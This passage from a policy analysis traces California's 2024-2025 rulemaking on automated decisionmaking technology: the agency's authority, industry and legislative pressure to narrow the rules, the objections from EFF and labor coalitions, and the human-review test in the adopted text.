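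The signers based their case for the agency's authority on the statute's open-ended list of topics, Proposition 24's stated purposes and the 1972 constitutional right to privacy. The ballot argument for that right warned about the misuse of information properly obtained for another purpose, and the state supreme court later held that the right applies to private companies as well as government. Consumer Reports, another consumer group, also told the agency that the rules were well within its authority.

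The law's text requires risk assessments where processing poses a significant risk and states their goal, so the agency can clearly require them in general. CalChamber accepted that voters had expressly authorized rules on them. The text does not list the technologies that create a significant risk, so Mactaggart's recollection does not show that the agency must exclude ADMT.

The absence of the words "artificial intelligence" proves little either, because a privacy law can cover the use of personal information without naming every technology that uses it. For example, the draft's requirement that AI suppliers share facts with their business customers applied only to systems trained on personal information. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, which replies to comments on the May 2025 draft, likewise says the rules protect privacy "regardless of the particular technology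 at issue". The agency had deleted the references to AI by then, but it maintained that the rules could still apply to personal information processed by AI.

CalChamber also argued that the statute only applied the existing opt-outs, such as the one for the sale of information, to businesses that use ADMT. But those opt-outs already applied whatever technology a business used, so on this reading the instruction to write ADMT rules would have added little. The agency's reading is more natural, since the statute calls for opt-out rights "with respect to businesses' use of" the technology. The failed bills do little to change this conclusion, because they are weak evidence of what voters authorized four years earlier.

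The legal effect of the statute's *goal* for risk assessments is less clear. The agency first read the goal as grounds for a direct ban on processing whose risks outweighed its benefits. The goal could instead describe what businesses should aim for when they assess themselves. The agency's reading seems stronger, because the agency has a general power to make rules that further the act's purposes. Letting the agency overrule a business's conclusion would be a reasonable way to enforce such a ban.

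The four outright bans are harder to defend. The statute describes weighing risks against benefits, while a ban settles the result in advance for every business and every use. The signers would have had to rely on the agency's general power, and CalChamber pointed out that the purposes behind that power also include "giving attention to the impact on business and innovation". The constitutional right helps show what the voters wanted to protect, but does not itself authorize the agency to make rules.

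The statute is just as clear that the agency must require cybersecurity audits, which the February comments mention only in passing.

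## How did the agency narrow the rules in 2025, and how did EFF respond?

The California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed its rules in the spring of 2025, after business groups, state legislators and Governor Gavin Newsom objected to their cost and scope. In the biggest change, the rules stopped covering software whose output a person properly reviews before deciding. EFF objected in an open letter in April, in testimony in May and in two joint letters in June. The agency adopted the narrowed text in July without further substantive changes.

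### The campaign for narrower rules

On 19 February 2025, eighteen members of the California Legislature, in *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025), asked the agency to redraft all of its regulations. They wrote that the rules would cost Californians $3.5 billion in the first year and $1 billion a year for the next ten, and would initially eliminate 98,000 jobs. They also denied that the agency had any authority to regulate AI.

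The California Chamber of Commerce had drafted the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule* (2025). The lead signer, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, confirmed this, while the Chamber declined to say whether it had played a role. The legislators presumably agreed with what they signed, but their letter adds little independent support to the Chamber's comments. EFF and its allies also shared drafts, as their overlapping letters of January and February show, but the groups that wrote those letters signed them.

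In *California Privacy Protection Agency's Overreach Will Drive Up Costs & Stifle Innovation*, CalChamber asked its members to speak at a board meeting and to write to the board, the legislature and the governor.

The written changes staff brought to the board on 4 April were still small. For the ADMT article, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Explanation of Modified Text of Proposed Regulations* (2025) lists a fixed compliance date and a clarification of which software an opt-out covers. But at that meeting, board member Alastair Mactaggart worried that an aggressive approach could bring industry lawsuits meant to overwhelm the agency's small staff with paperwork, according to KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side*.

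The agency also had to finish the rules within a year of November 2024 or start again, according to Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025).

EFF and 27 other organizations responded with an open letter on 15 April. They urged the board not to abandon the rules or cut them so far that it failed to do what voters had ordered. They objected to the legislators' demand for a complete redraft and to the January removal of Vinhcent Le, a board member who had championed protections for consumers and workers.

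The signers' most pointed argument was that many of the business groups telling the agency to defer to the legislature were also opposing bills on automated decisions in the legislature. If so, deferring might have resulted in no rules at all. But the signers did not address the cost estimates, the most concrete part of the legislators' case. They also misdated Proposition 24 to 2022, though the error does not affect their argument.

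Newsom wrote to the board on 23 April (Fisher Phillips, *Battle Over California's Proposed AI Rules*). He warned of "significant unintended consequences" and "substantial costs" and said the agency could meet its obligations without going beyond its mandate. Jacob Snow of the ACLU of Northern California told KQED that it was unfortunate to see industry talking points in a governor's letter.

Staff released a much narrower draft a week later. The timing suggests that the governor's letter mattered, but it probably did not start the effort to narrow the rules. The governor was backing an existing proposal to roll them back, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California regulator weakens AI rules*, and his office had been raising concerns with staff for a year.

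At the board meeting on 1 May, chair Jennifer Urban worried that staff had cut the rules "to the bone". Danielle Kando-Kaiser, lobbying for Consumer Reports and EFF, said the agency seemed to have weakened important definitions, including the one for ADMT. A lobbyist for the California African-American Chamber of Commerce, also quoted in Privacy Daily, called the changes a "step in the right direction". Board member Brandie Nonnecke feared that businesses could end up "writing the exam by which they're graded". The board, including Nonnecke and Urban, still voted unanimously to seek comments on the draft.

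Staff estimated that the changes would cut businesses' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million, Jefferson Public Radio reported. That reduction of more than 80 percent shows how much the agency had given up. The $834 million figure is less than a quarter of the legislators' $3.5 billion, so the two estimates must have counted different costs or used different methods.

### What the agency changed

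The May 2025 draft and the adopted text differ only in small clarifications, so the table treats them together.

| Subject | November 2024 draft | May 2025 draft and adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of ADMT | Software that carries out a decision, replaces human decisionmaking or is a key factor in it | Software that replaces human decisionmaking, including where a business uses its output without "human involvement" |
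| Criminal justice | On the list of significant decisions | Off the list |
| Behavioral advertising | Opt-out right with no exceptions, and a risk assessment | No specific duties; the older opt-out from ads based on activity across different companies' sites remains |
| AI training | Opt-out right for training certain ADMT, and a risk assessment for training certain ADMT or AI | No opt-out right; a risk assessment for training ADMT for significant decisions, or software that recognizes faces or emotions, verifies identity or profiles people's bodies |
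| Notice after an adverse decision | Required for some decisions, such as firing someone or rejecting a tenant | Not required |
| Software's output about a person | Business must disclose it on request | Business may include it in its explanation |
| Processing whose risks outweigh its benefits | Banned | No ban; restricting or prohibiting it is the stated "goal" of a risk assessment |
| Yearly report to the agency | Abridged risk assessments | Number of assessments, categories of information involved and an executive's sworn statement |

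The agency also took insurance and essential goods off the list of significant decisions. It stopped covering decisions about "access to" the remaining services, a phrase critics thought could include a map app giving directions to a clinic, according to Freshfields' *California Privacy Agency Narrows Proposed AI-Related Regulations* (2025).

The changes to the opt-out exceptions were mixed for EFF's side. The agency no longer required employers relying on the hiring exception to show that their software was necessary, a test EFF's side had wanted made stricter. But it also deleted the exception for security, fraud prevention and safety, which the January worker letter had asked it only to tighten.

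In its final statement of reasons, the California Privacy Protection Agency said it was focusing on "a higher-risk use of ADMT at this time", meaning use without any human involvement. It wanted to make the rules simpler for businesses and closer to those of other jurisdictions, and said it might revisit the definitions later. It also cited simplicity as a reason for dropping criminal justice and behavioral advertising, and did not argue that those uses were harmless.

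Other jurisdictions' rules support the narrowing less clearly than the agency implied. The agency cited Colorado as a model, but Colorado's rules also address automated processing that involves a person. *CPPA's draft automated decision-making rules unpacked*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described the agency's much wider 2023 definition as in line with the broadest parts of Colorado's rules.

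By its own account, the California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed the definition as a policy choice, not because the law required it. When a commenter argued that the agency could regulate only fully automated systems, it replied that the statute was not limited to "solely" automated decisions. It considered both its old and new definitions lawful.

### The letter from privacy and civil rights groups

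EFF signed two letters on 2 June, the last day for comments. One, again titled *Comments on Proposed Risk Assessments and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, came from EFF, the ACLU of Northern California and five other groups. The groups said the new draft made "significant concessions" to industry pressure and objected to three changes.

The signers argued that the new definition of ADMT excluded software whenever a person had "even glancing involvement" in the decision. They also thought the definition fell short of the statute, which requires the rules to cover profiling, including predictions of people's performance at work. The agency replied that its rules covered such predictions when a business used ADMT to make a significant decision based on them. That leaves out predictions a manager reviews before deciding, which were the signers' main concern.

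They also objected to the removal of criminal justice from the rules, warning that it would leave people exposed to software that keeps them in prison or sends more police to their neighborhoods. These harms are serious, but the rules never applied to government bodies, so the clearer loss was protection from private businesses such as bail bond companies.

The signers also wanted the agency to restore the ban on processing whose risks outweigh its benefits. They argued that repeating the statute's goal was not enough, and that an assessment must contain the company's "actual weighing" of risks and benefits.

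The adopted text makes that weighing harder to check. A business must still identify the benefits and harms and determine which are greater, but the *risk assessment report*, which the agency can demand, does not have to list the benefits or harms. A property company that scores rental applicants could submit a report describing its purpose, data, safeguards and decision to go ahead without naming any harm to applicants.

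### The labor coalition's letter

EFF's other letter of 2 June came from a coalition of 41 organizations, most of them unions and worker groups. They complained that the agency had adopted none of their January recommendations. They were also disappointed by several changes that the privacy groups' letter did not discuss:

- **Notice:** A fast-food worker might never learn that an algorithm had fired them, and so would not know to ask for an explanation.
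- **Explanations:** An employer could answer a request without revealing the software's actual output.
- **Opt-outs:** An employer no longer had to evaluate its software before claiming the hiring or work-assignment exceptions.
- **Contractors:** The rules no longer covered the assignment of work to independent contractors, such as gig drivers.

The point about notice is especially strong. The adopted rules require businesses to give notice before using ADMT, but they can include it in the general privacy notice people receive when a business collects their information. An employer can also give one notice for the regular use of a program, so a worker may have seen it years before a decision that matters to them.

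The point about explanations is correct but somewhat overstated. A business does not have to reveal a score, but it must explain the software's logic well enough for the person to understand how the software used their information to produce its output. An explanation that omits the score might not meet that requirement.

The signers' concern about contractors, which included "robo-firings" by gig platforms, applies to only part of the adopted definition. The definition covers the assignment of work only for employees, but it lists pay, suspension and termination without that limit. A gig platform that automatically suspends a driver therefore seems to be covered, while one that automatically decides which driver gets a ride is not.

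The coalition also cited a staff estimate that only 10 percent of firms covered by the CCPA would be subject to the ADMT rules. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the estimate was that 90 percent of the businesses *initially required to comply* would no longer have to. The two versions agree only if the earlier draft would have applied to every firm the CCPA covers.

The signers concluded from the 10 percent figure that the rules would protect an even smaller share of workers, because not everyone at a covered firm is subject to its software. That does not follow, because the covered firms could employ far more than 10 percent of the workforce if they are mostly large employers.

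### Is a glance enough to avoid the rules?

A glance is not enough under the adopted text, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026). Human involvement requires a reviewer who does all of the following:

- knows how to interpret the software's output and use it to make the decision
- reviews and analyzes the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision
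- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

Some businesses also read this as a demanding standard. They asked the California Privacy Protection Agency not to require review of each individual result, which they would have had little reason to do if a glance were enough. In its replies, the agency said that analyzing the output includes "devoting the necessary time and resources". But it also said that a reviewer need not examine *all* the information, and it declined to add a requirement of sufficient time to the text of the rules.

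To see the effect of the new definition, suppose an employer's software gives a job applicant 42 points out of 100, and a recruiter sees the score before rejecting her.

Under the December 2023 draft, the software is ADMT because it helps the recruiter decide, however little the recruiter relies on the score.

Under the November 2024 draft, the software counts as ADMT if its score was a primary factor in the rejection, but not if the score was one minor consideration among many.

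Under the adopted rules, whether the software counts as ADMT depends on how the recruiter reviewed the application. It is still ADMT if the recruiter rejects the applicant on the score alone, without opening her résumé, or if the software rejects everyone below 50 before a recruiter sees them. But if the recruiter understands the score, reads the résumé and is free to overrule the software, the software is not ADMT, even if the score was the main reason for the rejection.

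That last case is the main loss for EFF's side. The signers had worried all along that people defer to software, and a recruiter can read a résumé carefully and still trust the score more than their own judgment. The November 2024 draft covered that recruiter's software, but the adopted rules do not.

If the software is ADMT, the employer must tell the applicant about it beforehand and explain its use if she asks. The employer can refuse to let her opt out if it uses the software only to assess her ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The November 2024 draft had a similar exception, so under the new definition she mainly loses the notice and the explanation.

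The signers' claim is more persuasive as a prediction about enforcement, because employers still classify their own software and their mistakes are hard to detect. Other commenters told the agency that businesses had used the same strategy to avoid New York City's law on hiring software.

The California Privacy Protection Agency answered that businesses could not "self-certify out of coverage", because a business that misclassified its software would be breaking the law. That is true, but the agency did not explain how it would detect misclassification. The yearly reports will not help much, since businesses count only the assessments they did.

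### The adopted rules

Both sides criticized the rules when the board adopted them on 24 July 2025. CalChamber (2025) predicted significant harm to the state's economy, called the agency's economic analysis "paper-thin" and complained that the board had seemingly ignored the governor and legislators. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the changes, which included removing every reference to AI, as the Chamber had asked. EPIC, which had signed both June letters, wrote in *Californians Deserve Better Than Newsom's DOGE But Better* that "industry is getting what it wants".

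Other businesses were happier. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Lessons Learned from California's Privacy Rulemaking*, published by the technology trade association CCIA, credited the agency with adopting many suggestions from CCIA and others. It argued that an automated decision is one that technology makes, and that the new definition spares businesses and regulators from judging how much help from software is too much. But they must now judge instead whether a person's review was thorough enough, which may be just as difficult.

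People still have the rights to notice, an explanation, and an opt-out or human appeal when software makes a decision without human involvement, such as when a bank automatically rejects loan applications. Businesses may not retaliate against people who use these rights.

Businesses must do some risk assessments even when a person makes every decision. This requirement covers employers that systematically observe their workers and use software to infer their performance, and businesses that use software to draw conclusions about people from their presence at places such as clinics, food pantries and union offices.

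The California Office of Administrative Law approved the regulations in its *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025), dated 22 September. The ADMT requirements apply from 1 January 2027, a year after the regulations took effect. Businesses have until 31 December 2027 to complete risk assessments for risky uses of personal information that began before 2026 and continue. The first cybersecurity audit certifications are due between April 2028 and April 2030, starting with the largest businesses.

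Baker McKenzie (2025) noted after the approval that the agency was considering further amendments. As of December 2026, there are no known amendments to the ADMT rules, lawsuits challenging them or EFF statements on their adoption.
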